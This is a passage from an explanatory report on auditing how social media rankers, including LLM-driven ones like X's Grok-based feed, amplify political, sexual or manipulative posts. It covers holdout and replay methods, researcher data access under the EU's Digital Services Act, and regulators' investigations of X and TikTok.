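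Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to show large effects. But the feed experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so the order doesn't prove that Meta wanted reassuring headlines. Wagner considers the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but not a model for later collaborations. The argument continues in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025), in which two of the project's academics reject a claim that researchers had let industry partners control how they coded variables.

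### A feed of random posts

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, March 2025) reports a more recent experiment on an Indian short-video platform with about 200 million users, which it calls TipTop to hide the platform's identity. The platform ranked posts to maximise the time people spent on the app. For the experiment, it showed two million users randomly chosen posts instead and left the ranker on for six million others.

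Over a month, people with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts, which in this study were mostly attacks on India's Muslim minority. They also used the app less, and roughly half of the drop came from viewing fewer posts of every kind. On Kalra's averages, people with ranked feeds viewed 247 posts, 19 of them toxic (7.7%), while those with random feeds viewed 212, about 14 of them toxic (6.5%). Measured as a share of posts viewed, the ranker amplified toxic content by about 18%.

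The average also combines opposite effects. Users who had previously seen the most toxic content saw 49% less of it. Those who had seen the least went from about 10 toxic posts a month to 13, because the ranker had been showing fewer such posts to people who avoided them.

TipTop treated acceptance of its terms of service as consent, so it didn't need to recruit volunteers. This avoids the selection problem in Meta's studies, but people who had been avoiding hateful posts got more of them without specifically agreeing to it.

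### When users affect one another

Reposts carry the ranker's choices into chronological feeds, as they did in Twitter's holdout. Statisticians call this interference.

A small holdout measures what changes for a few people when everyone else's feed stays the same. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the difference between giving everyone one algorithm and giving everyone another the "global treatment effect", and a holdout can misestimate it. On a hypothetical platform, right-leaning posts would make up 15% of feeds if everyone had a chronological feed and 24% if everyone had a ranked one. If the company keeps 1% of users on chronological feeds, reposts from the other 99% raise the right-leaning share of those feeds to 18%. The company would measure amplification of 33% (24 ÷ 18), although switching everyone from chronological to ranked feeds would increase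 the share by 60% (24 ÷ 15).

Writers adapting to the ranker cause a similar problem. If angry posts do well under the ranker, people will write more of them, and the held-out users will see those too. An increase in angry posts that affected both feeds equally would not show up in the comparison.

Reposts matter less on TipTop, where users rarely follow each other and tend to share videos through WhatsApp. But creators there kept tailoring their posts to the ranker because 99% of users still had it, so the experiment can't show what they would post if the ranker were removed for everyone.

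Users' old habits can also hide an effect, as Gauthier and colleagues suspect happened on X. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares experiments that remove a feature to asking long-time users of a language-learning app to stop for a week. They would forget little, but that would not mean the app had taught them little. Twitter's holdout largely avoids this problem for people who never had the ranker.

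Effects on individuals may also spread to other people. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook showed Americans which of their friends had voted. It produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through friends, so a study of direct effects alone would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

They argue that these problems usually push estimates towards zero, so a null result is only weak evidence of no effect on society as a whole. That seems right for most feed experiments, though it doesn't show that a large effect exists. Some designs exaggerate effects instead. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) considers experiments that assign creators, not viewers, to groups. If a platform boosts half its political creators, their posts push the other half's posts out of the feed, so the difference between the groups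 overstates the effect of boosting all of them.

Companies can reduce interference by assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that social media companies have long used this method to test products, but Meta's 2020 studies assigned individuals. Assigning clusters makes the results less precise. If the people in each cluster see much the same posts, a million users in 2,000 clusters may provide little more information than 2,000 independent users. Some interference also remains, because many posts cross between clusters and the whole platform shares the same writers.

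### A holdout for an LLM-driven ranker

No company appears to have published results from a holdout experiment comparing an LLM-driven ranker with its predecessor for political, sexual or manipulative posts. Such an experiment would use the same basic method as Twitter's, but the company would have to decide which part of the old system to keep.

| What the held-out group keeps | What the comparison measures |
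|---|---|
| The old transformer, with current labels and score weights | The effect of the new ranking model |
| The old instruction, given to the same language model | The effect of the new wording |
| The old labelling model, with the current ranker | The effect of relabelling posts |
| The whole old system | The effect of the entire update |

For a holdout on the labelling model, the company has to keep the old model running and give every post two sets of labels, because saved labels don't cover new posts. On X, this could reveal changes to Grok's labels that nobody could find in the public code. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), Grok labels posts for "slop" and political inclination.

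For a prompted ranker, the company must save the exact version of the language model along with the instruction. Otherwise, a routine model update could change the "frozen" group's rankings even if the instruction stays the same.

A transformer trained on engagement is the hardest part of the old feed to freeze. If the old model keeps learning from all users, most of its new data will come from people with the new feed, and it may start to reproduce the new model's rankings. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) analyses this kind of contamination. If the old model stops learning, it will gradually get worse at handling new authors and topics. After six months, the company might mistake the effects of the old model's age for effects of the difference in design.

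One solution is to give two equal groups, perhaps 5% of users each, the old and new designs respectively, and train a separate model on each group's data. Equal groups matter because a model trained on 1% of users would probably predict less accurately than one trained on 99%, whichever design was better. Both models would have less data than the one that serves everybody else, so the result might not match the live feed exactly.

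The company should run the experiment for at least six months to give users time to adapt. It should also publish a dated list of every change to either group's feed, including emergency ones. If Meta had done this in 2020, readers could have compared the weeks before and after each change.

### Replaying old requests

A company can get an initial answer much faster by replaying logged requests. An auditor can sample these requests, give the logged candidates for each one to the old and new rankers, and compare the resulting feeds. *PEAR* (2026) describes a similar procedure for an industrial search system. Engineers first replay past requests, then send copies of live requests to the new version without showing anyone its results, and finally test it on real users.

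Suppose political posts make up 10% of the candidates in a million logged requests. The old ranker's feeds are 12% political and the new ranker's are 15%. Both rankers ordered the same posts for the same users at the same times, so the new ranker increased the political share by 25% over the old one. Relative to the candidate pool, the old ranker amplified political posts by 20% and the new one by 50%.

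For each sampled request, the company would need to log:

- every candidate, including those that lost, with the reason for any removal by a filter;
- the user's history and other inputs exactly as the ranker received them;
- the labels, score weights, model versions and full instructions in use;
- the final order, and which posts appeared on the screen;
- the probability of showing each post, if the system made any random choices.

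Logging every request would be expensive and would create a very sensitive archive. A platform with a billion requests a day could keep one in a thousand and still have a million. It would need to choose them at random, because saving only requests that led to complaints would distort the result.

Phoenix is relatively easy to replay because it scores each post separately. A prompted language model may choose differently if the list is reordered, and may give different answers even to the same prompt, so an auditor would have to reproduce the exact list and run it several times. A system like OneRec, which generates video codes directly, has no list of candidates to replay. The auditor could only give both versions the same user histories and compare what they produce.

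Replay can't show how people would respond to the new feed. Someone who saw 15% political posts instead of 12% might reply to more of them, and the ranker would then add more. Others might mute the accounts that post them. The logged candidates also come from the old system, so replaying only the ranking step misses any change in how a new system finds posts. If replay shows a 25% increase and a live holdout shows 60% after six months, the changes that replay misses may account for much of the gap.

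The logs also contain no reactions to posts that nobody saw. If the old system sometimes chose posts at random, statisticians can partly correct for this by giving more weight to reactions to posts that were unlikely to appear. A reply to a post that had a 10% chance of appearing counts ten times. This doesn't work for posts that had no chance of appearing. *Beyond IPS* (2026) examines how to evaluate advertising systems that never logged these probabilities, using a simulation with 10,000 users and 1,000 advertisements in which the right answer is known. On a real feed, checking the estimate against the right answer requires a live test.

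Outsiders can't replay X's feed without the models and labels that X has withheld. An auditor would need X's cooperation, or the legal power to demand it, to replay even a single request.

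## What data can outside researchers obtain, and where does access fail?

EU law has let researchers apply for platforms' internal records since October 2025, but regulators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026. Public data, such as posts and like counts, is easier to get, but it can't show whether a ranker amplified anything. The tools that supply it also leave out many posts users see.

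### Two routes under the DSA

Both routes come from Article 40 of the DSA and cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. Bruns (2026) points out in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the researchers can be based outside the EU.

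Article 40(12) lets researchers request data that is already public. They apply directly to the platform, which decides whether to grant access. They can work for a non-profit body instead of a university, according to the Romanian regulator ANCOM's *Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40*. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) add that they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and access only what the research needs. Platforms must grant access "without undue delay", but the DSA sets no deadline in days.

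Article 40(4) is for data the public can't see, such as exposure logs and moderation records, the examples that Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Finally, Access*, give. It is open only to vetted researchers, who must belong to a research organisation and need approval for each project. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, fills in the procedure:

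1. The researcher decides what to ask for. Each platform must publish a catalogue of its data, but applicants can also request data that isn't in it.
2. The researcher applies through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. The application must explain why the research needs the data, how the team will protect it and who is paying. The team must also promise to publish its results free of charge.
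3. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides within 80 working days, or later if it gives reasons. For most large platforms, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can apply through their own country's coordinator, but it can only offer an opinion.
4. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" with the dates and conditions of access, and publishes a summary.
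5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The coordinator decides within another 15 days. The platform can then propose mediation at its own expense, but the outcome doesn't bind the coordinator.
6. The platform transfers the data or opens a secure processing environment, a closed computer system in which researchers can analyse data without taking it away.

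The operator of a secure environment must log what researchers do in it and give them enough computing power. In a feed audit, researchers may need that power to run their own labelling models on posts they can't copy out.

A platform may also be able to appeal against the reasoned request under Irish broadcasting law. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson, suggests that it may need to do so if it thinks the researcher is entitled to no data at all.

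### Requests so far

Coordinators had received 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). On 16 September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that coordinators still hadn't approved any of the applications, according to Bruns's notes on the talk. By then, the standard 80 working days had passed for all 49.

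Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe one refusal. Their team applied for data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, to study whether paid influencers and live streams had helped amplify candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's tools didn't supply, content that users had reported, and internal moderation guidelines. Coimisiún na Meán refused on 19 February 2026, after finding that the application failed five of seven criteria.

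Some of the failures were procedural. The team couldn't prove that its members worked at universities, because it had sent documents in a language that isn't official in Ireland. But the regulator also found that the researchers had not properly justified the data and time frames they requested, or shown that they could keep the data secure. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They applied before much of the official guidance came out, so later applicants' experience may differ.

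Researchers must also specify data they have never seen, a harder problem that Bertaglia, Annabell and colleagues call an inherent standoff in *The Great Data Standoff*. The catalogues should help, but Bruns describes them as highly superficial so far. X's published code partly makes up for this by naming the predictions, labels and filters that its system uses. For example, an applicant can ask for X's prediction of whether a user will report a post, without having to guess that X makes one.

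### The fine on X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision that a company had broken the DSA (Chan, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*). *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that €40 million of this was for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. The rest concerned X's blue checkmarks and advertisement archive.

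The Commission found that X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, tightly limited the amount and duration of access, and used its terms of service to ban researchers from scraping (collecting public pages with software). The decision also established that platforms can't use prices to restrict research or reject people because of their location or affiliation (Digital Watch, *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*). Researchers who track applications to platforms had recorded no one getting direct access from X. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, reports that X either rejected applicants or kept sending them more questions.

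In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct this. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the plan includes free access to public data, faster screening, and new terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape. X must make the changes by mid-January 2027 and then submit an independent audit of them. The board of national coordinators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

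The plan leaves X considerable discretion over researchers' access. X must supply "appropriate volumes of data", but nobody has defined what is appropriate. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X has promised only to stop banning scraping in its contracts, so it could still block researchers' software by technical means. A court challenge to the Commission's decision is also pending, and if X wins, its obligations to researchers could change.

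Researchers can also sue for access. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International quota-free access to public data until 30 June for research on Hungary's election (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). Other groups may find this harder to repeat, because EU case law hasn't yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA against platforms (Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*).

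The Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok breached the rules on access to public data, because their procedures are burdensome and their tools supply incomplete or unreliable data. A final decision against either company could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. When the Commission summarised its enforcement of data access in May 2026, it mentioned a decision against X but none against Meta or TikTok.

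### Privacy and trade secrets

Bruns reports that while the EU was drafting the delegated act, platforms argued that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers might handle it carelessly. This worry has a precedent in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data that an academic's personality quiz had collected on tens of millions of Facebook users.

Platforms have a strong privacy argument for withholding exposure logs, because a list of every post someone saw in a month could reveal their health, sexuality or politics even with their name removed. Researchers can reduce this risk by working in secure environments or requesting data on fewer users. The privacy argument is much weaker for public posts. As Bekavac and Palmieri observe, X sold similar access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, so it can hardly claim that the data is too confidential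 for researchers.

Platforms can also object that rankers contain trade secrets. Competitors might copy a company's score weights, and spammers might use them to game the feed. Under the delegated act, commercial concerns can change how researchers get access but don't automatically justify refusing it. For example, a researcher could use secret weights inside a secure environment and publish only the weights' effect on political posts. X would struggle to make this objection about the score weights it published in August, but Meta and TikTok could still make it about theirs.

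The meaning of "publicly accessible" is also in dispute. According to a legal analysis in Verfassungsblog (2025), researchers should get any information that platforms display publicly. Platforms have used narrower definitions, which exclude some posts they recommend to strangers.

### Research tools and what they leave out

For years, many researchers relied on tools that platforms offered voluntarily. Twitter had a free academic API, an interface through which software can request data, until the company withdrew it in 2023. Meta's CrowdTangle let researchers and journalists follow public Facebook and Instagram posts and count reactions to them until Meta closed it in 2024. Researchers now mainly use the following tools.

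| Tool | Limits that researchers reported | Data fields per post |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Content Library | 1,000 queries a week; leaves out accounts with too few followers | 100, compared with 236 that Instagram sends to a user's browser |
| TikTok Research API | 1,000 calls a day; leaves out creators who are under 18 or in Canada | 32, compared with 186 that TikTok sends to a user's browser |
| X's paid API | $5,000 a month for the Pro tier | – |

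Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested the research tools for Instagram and TikTok by comparing them with feeds recorded by sock puppet accounts. One account used Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, around the US election, and another used TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025, before the German election. Between March and June 2025, the researchers tried to find the more than 4,000 recorded posts through the companies' tools.

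Meta's follower threshold alone excluded 49.35% of the posts that Instagram had shown. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became inaccessible within weeks, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. These figures come from accounts used to seek out political content, so the shares could be quite different for an ordinary user's feed. Both companies have since changed their definitions of public data.

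The data also omit moderation labels, labels for AI-generated content and signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach. These omissions matter as much as the missing posts because an auditor needs those fields to separate the effect of a language model's labels from the effect of the ranking.

In *TikTok's Research API*, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) queried the API for about 260,000 videos from users' donated data. It initially returned nothing for 70,239 of them. By scraping TikTok's website, the researchers found that about 36% of the missing videos were deleted or private and most of the others were still public. Even after repeated attempts, about one in eight videos in the full sample was public but unavailable through the API. These included advertisements, all the videos of some popular creators and a statement by TikTok's chief executive with more than 30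 million views.

Some of these losses came from an apparent fault in the API. When the team requested a batch of 100 videos that included deleted ones, the API sometimes left out public videos too. The API can also return wrong data. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found inaccurate figures, a problem TikTok seemed to have fixed by September 2024. Studies from before then may contain unnoticed errors.

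Some posts are missing because they disappeared from the platform before auditors collected them, a problem that affects scraping as well as research tools. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) found that 12% of posts had disappeared 26 days after publication, and 20% after 215 days. TikTok reports removing only about 1% of posts, so users probably deleted most of the missing ones.

Missing posts can hide amplification. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 posts in a ranked feed (20%) are political, compared with 18% in a chronological feed that the auditor labelled at the time. The ranked feed then amplifies political posts by 11%. If the auditor waits a few weeks before fetching the ranked posts through an API, and 20% of the political posts and 10% of the others are no longer available, 160 of the remaining 880 posts (18.2%) will be political, and the measured amplification will be only 1%. Fetching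 both feeds after the same delay would remove most of this error, unless posts from one feed were more likely to disappear.

### Legal risks in the United States and Britain

American researchers have no general legal right to platform data. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that senators have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would create one. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the government powers to set up a system of researcher access, but none exists yet.

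In September 2026 a British taskforce reported that researchers still face significant barriers to obtaining social media data (Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data for research*). It recommends clearer guidance on scraping soon and a legal "safe harbor" for it later. It also proposes an independent body that would pass platforms' non-public data to researchers. That body could help audits of feeds the most, because scraping can't reveal what a platform showed to particular users, but it will take the longest to set up.

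Researchers who have no right to data often have to scrape it, and the law on scraping is unsettled. In 2022 a US appeals court found that the company hiQ Labs probably hadn't broken the federal anti-hacking law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a lower court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms of service. A platform may therefore still be able to sue scrapers for breaching its terms, as it may with fake accounts. Even a case that fails, like X's against a nonprofit in 2024, can cost a small organisation a lot in legal fees.

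Companies can also apply pressure without suing. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and other New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements through volunteers' browsers. Facebook said they had put users' privacy at risk. The same year, AlgorithmWatch ended its Instagram project on pictures of undressed people, saying Facebook had threatened the organization. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

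Bekavac and Mayer report that some platforms require researchers who use their official tools to submit drafts before publication. TikTok gives non-academic researchers a closed computing environment where it can monitor all their work, and its employees manually check larger queries before releasing the results. A secure environment under the DSA can instead belong to a third party, which would be better for auditing the company itself.

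### Why public posts and counts are not enough

Even with perfect access to public data, researchers could not measure amplification. Suppose an insulting post has 1,000 likes and a calm one has 250. Each post may have been seen by 10,000 people, with 10% liking the insult and 2.5% liking the calm post. Or 40,000 people may have seen the insult and 10,000 the calm post, with 2.5% liking each. The like counts are the same in both cases, but the ranker gave the insult more reach only in the second.

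X's view counts would settle this question. But suppose the views were 40,000 and 10,000, all from the ranked feed, and the auditor then obtained the platform's records.

| | Insult | Calm post |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Times the post entered a candidate pool | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of those times that the system showed it | 10% | 20% |

When each post was in the candidate pool, the ranker selected the calm post twice as often as the insult. The insult got more views because it entered eight times as many pools. Its author may have had more followers, or the retrieval step may have favoured it. An auditor who saw only the view counts might blame the ranker for a difference that arose before ranking.

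View counts also don't show how many of the 40,000 viewers already followed the author. Followers might have seen the insult in a chronological feed too, but strangers saw it only because the feed was ranked.

### What to request for an LLM-driven ranker

The European Commission's delegated act lists examples of data that researchers can request, and several are well suited to a feed audit. The list doesn't guarantee access, because each application must still show that the data is necessary and proportionate. The last column below is therefore an interpretation of the law that no coordinator had tested by mid-September 2026.

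| Item | What it would show | Does the law plausibly cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions: which posts appeared on each user's screen, when and in what position | How common each kind of post was in the feed | Yes. The list includes individual users' exposure to content. |
| Candidate sets, including posts that lost and reasons for removal | What the system passed over | Probably, as data about recommendations, if the platform has kept them |
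| Scores and the forecasts behind them | Why one post beat another | Probably, on the same condition |
| Model and prompt versions, with dates | Which update changed the feed | Version histories probably. The full text of prompts is less certain, and a copy of the model is doubtful. |
| Content labels, with the labelling model's version and confidence | Whether labels or ranking changed a post's reach | Mostly yes. The list includes data on moderation systems and moderated content. |
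| Action weights, bonuses and discounts | How the company turned forecasts into an order | Probably, though companies may call them trade secrets |
| Experiment assignments | Which users had which ranker | Probably. The list includes the results of A/B tests, which compare randomly assigned versions. |

Candidate sets and scores may be the hardest data to get. X reportedly keeps scored candidates for only three minutes, so it could truthfully say that last month's data no longer exists. Under the delegated act, this can be a reason to change a request. An applicant should therefore ask for future data and propose that the platform save a small sample, but it is unclear whether a coordinator could force the platform to keep records it normally deletes.

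The applicant should also adapt the request to the ranker's design. For a prompted language model, the applicant should ask for the complete prompt, with the posts in their original order. For a generative system like OneRec, the applicant could ask for the probabilities the model gave to the videos it produced, instead of the candidate sets.

Suppose a team wants to know whether X's new ranker raises the share of political posts from 15% to 16%, and X has kept a holdout group of accounts on the old ranker. The team could request data on 1,200 randomly chosen adult EU accounts from the holdout and 1,200 from the accounts on the new ranker, with one randomly chosen feed per account per day for 28 days. At 35 posts per feed, each account would provide 980 posts. With an intra-account correlation of 0.05, the formulas used earlier for sock puppets give a minimum of about 1,050 accounts per group,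 so 1,200 leaves some margin. This calculation could help an applicant show that the amount of data requested is proportionate.

The team also doesn't need data on every post that was considered but not shown. If each feed began with 2,000 candidate posts, requesting all of them would produce about 134 million records. Requesting only the 35 posts shown in each feed and a random 100 of the others would reduce this to about 9 million. The team can then count each of those 100 posts about 20 times to estimate what the whole pool contained. Studying rare sexual posts would require data from many more accounts, so the team would need a stronger justification for collecting it.

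If a coordinator approved only two of the items, impressions and experiment assignments would be the most useful. With them, the team could label the posts itself and measure how much the new ranker changed users' exposure, much as Huszár and colleagues did on Twitter. The other items would help explain the change, but the team could not measure it without impressions.

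## What can regulators and appointed auditors check that researchers cannot?

The European Commission supervises how the largest platforms handle systemic risks under the DSA. It can order a company to hand over records that researchers can only request, question the company's staff and search its offices. Auditors hired by the platforms also get inside access. Neither the Commission nor these auditors appear to have published a measurement of how much an LLM-driven ranker amplifies political, sexual or manipulative posts.

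### What the DSA lets an inspector demand

| Instrument | What it could reveal about a ranker |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment, which the platform writes every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on risk | Which harms the company considered, and how serious it thought they were |
| Yearly independent audit | Whether the company met its DSA duties, in the auditor's opinion |
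| Request for information | Design documents, test results and exposure data |
| Interviews and inspections | How engineers explain the system, and what the company's files contain |
| Order to explain an algorithm or give access to it | How the ranker works and how the company tested it |
| Retention order | Records that the company might otherwise delete |

Two articles of the law matter most for feeds. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that Article 34 requires platforms to assess how the design of their recommender systems influences systemic risks, and that Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The risks include harm to elections and public debate, so the law covers political ranking.

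Vetted researchers may get some of the same data as regulators and auditors, but they can't make an engineer answer questions. A retention order could also preserve the scored candidate posts that X reportedly deletes within minutes, if the Commission wrote the order to cover them.

### Who pays the auditor?

The platform chooses and pays its auditor. The DSA has rules meant to protect the auditor's independence. The fee can't depend on the result, the same firm can't audit a platform for more than ten years in a row, and it can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year. But an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason not to be too harsh, as in financial auditing.

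The platforms published the first round of audit reports in late 2024. Ernst & Young audited Facebook and Instagram, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. The auditors' checks on recommender systems were mostly about whether the terms of service describe the main factors that determine what people see, and whether users can choose a feed that isn't based on profiling. They could do much of this by reading documents, interviewing staff and trying out the settings.

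These checks are useful, but they provide little evidence about amplification. A company could truthfully state that viewing time affects its ranking, and an auditor could confirm it, without either learning whether ranking by viewing time doubles the share of political posts.

### X's switch to a Grok-based ranker

The Commission began investigating X in December 2023. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents about its recommender and recent changes to it, ordered X to keep documents about future changes, and requested access to some of X's commercial APIs (eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*). It wanted to know whether X's algorithms boosted a single narrative and hid other views (Oman Observer's *EU steps up probe into Musk's X, days ahead of Trump inauguration*). A year later it extended the retention order to the end of 2026, this time covering documents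 about Grok (Deccan Chronicle's *EU Commission Has Ordered X To Retain All Grok Documents*).

On 26 January 2026 the Commission widened the inquiry to include X's announced switch to a "Grok-based recommender system" (SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*). An inspector would have to examine Phoenix's forecasts and Grok's labels separately, because either could cause right-leaning posts to gain reach after the switch.

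The same day, the Commission opened a separate investigation into Grok's other functions on X, including the spread of manipulated sexual images (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok as a potential risk in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle studied Grok as a chatbot, so these findings bear mainly on the images case and are at most a hint about how carefully X assessed Phoenix.

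In January 2025, Musk dismissed European politicians' accusations of election meddling as an affront to democracy and free speech. The Commission could still impose interim measures if X makes no meaningful changes (Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*), accept commitments from the company, or find a breach. On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open. The fine X received in December 2025 concerned other matters, including researchers' access to data, and didn't settle whether X's ranker favours anyone.

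### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The TikTok case is further along. On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the "rabbit hole" effect of its For You feed. The more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

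*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said they obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because they were concerned about repetition. It is unclear when they collected the videos or which ranker design TikTok was using.

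One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is plausible, because an inspector can watch a few dieting videos on an account and see what the feed shows next without knowing how the ranker works. But the officials kept their methods secret to stop platforms from gaming the tests, so nobody outside the case can yet judge how good the evidence is.

The Commission says TikTok's safeguards don't work well enough. TikTok uses "dispersion" to avoid recommending a series of similar videos, but the Commission says this doesn't reduce their frequency enough. It also says that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission's explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), is that the ranker puts viewing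 time ahead of users' stated choices. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on explicit preferences, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly.

In its risk report for 2025, TikTok recognises that repeated viewing can harm people even when every video follows the rules. Isola finds gaps in how the company rated that risk. TikTok gave a single set of ratings, "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them, to a broad category that also includes dangerous challenges and spending too long on the app. It supported the lower rating partly with figures on videos removed for breaking its rules, but dispersion deals with videos that don't break them. Figures on removed self-harm videos, for example, don't show whether a user is still getting one permitted video about sadness after another.

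Whether dispersion appears to work could also depend on the measure. Suppose an account gets 60 weight-loss videos out of 200. If TikTok spaces them out so that no two appear in a row, the feed will pass a test for consecutive repeats perfectly, though weight-loss videos still make up 30% of it. An auditor should count both consecutive repeats and the total number of weight-loss videos.

TikTok may already have better data on this. Martin writes that Bloomberg reported on an internal review showing that the company had kept about 10% of its users as a control group, without changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A regulator could compare that group's feeds with everyone else's, using the holdout method described earlier. But withholding protections can put users at risk. The control group included a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing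 a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. That doesn't establish that the missing changes caused the death, but a company needs a very good reason to withhold a change from millions of people when it expects the change to protect them.

TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented its platform's architecture. It can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms the findings, TikTok could face a fine, possibly in 2027 (AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026)).

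### A missing assessment doesn't prove bias

Article 34 requires companies to look for risks. A company that launched a new ranker without studying its effect on elections could breach that duty even if the ranker later proved to treat every party alike. A company that studied its ranker carefully and found that it gives one party 20% more reach than a chronological feed could still meet both this duty and the duty to mitigate risks, provided it took effective steps against any risk to elections.

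The Commission could use X's documents alone, without labelling any posts, to decide that X failed to assess its switch to Grok. It would therefore be wrong to report such a decision as EU proof that X's algorithm is biased.

The Commission's accusation against TikTok goes further, because showing that the safeguards fail requires evidence of what users see. But it doesn't need to show that TikTok favours dieting videos over cooking videos, because a ranker that treats both subjects alike can still harm people who get hundreds of dieting videos.

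### The French criminal inquiry

In July 2025, French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into a more direct allegation, that someone had manipulated X's algorithm for foreign interference (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*). The investigation followed complaints from a member of parliament and a senior official at a public institution. The prosecutors asked X for access to its recommendation algorithm and real-time data. X refused, saying it had a legal right to do so and that the case served "a political agenda" (ThePrint).

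Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reports that police searched X's Paris office in February 2026 with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. By then the inquiry also covered content generated by Grok. Musk didn't appear for questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that on 7 May the prosecutor put investigating judges in charge and asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which isn't a finding of guilt.

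The prosecutors don't appear to have published any measurements of X's feed. Their powers are better suited to establishing intent. An internal message ordering engineers to boost a party would be strong evidence of it, even if the boost was too small for sock puppets to detect.

### Is the inspected system the one that users get?

A company could show an inspector one ranker and run another. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A mismatch can also be accidental, for example if an engineer updates the model but not the documentation. Musk promised in July 2026 that auditors would compare X's public code with the code running on its servers, but a single comparison would go out of date with the next release.

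An auditor with legal access could check the match in four steps:

1. The company records which version of the model, score weights, labels and any prompt it used for each request. It also publishes a hash of each version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. Volunteers record their feeds without the company knowing who they are.
3. The company hands over a hash of its complete logs for that period. Only then does the auditor reveal which users took part, so the company can't tidy up those users' records without changing the hash. The auditor compares the logged posts and their order with the recordings.
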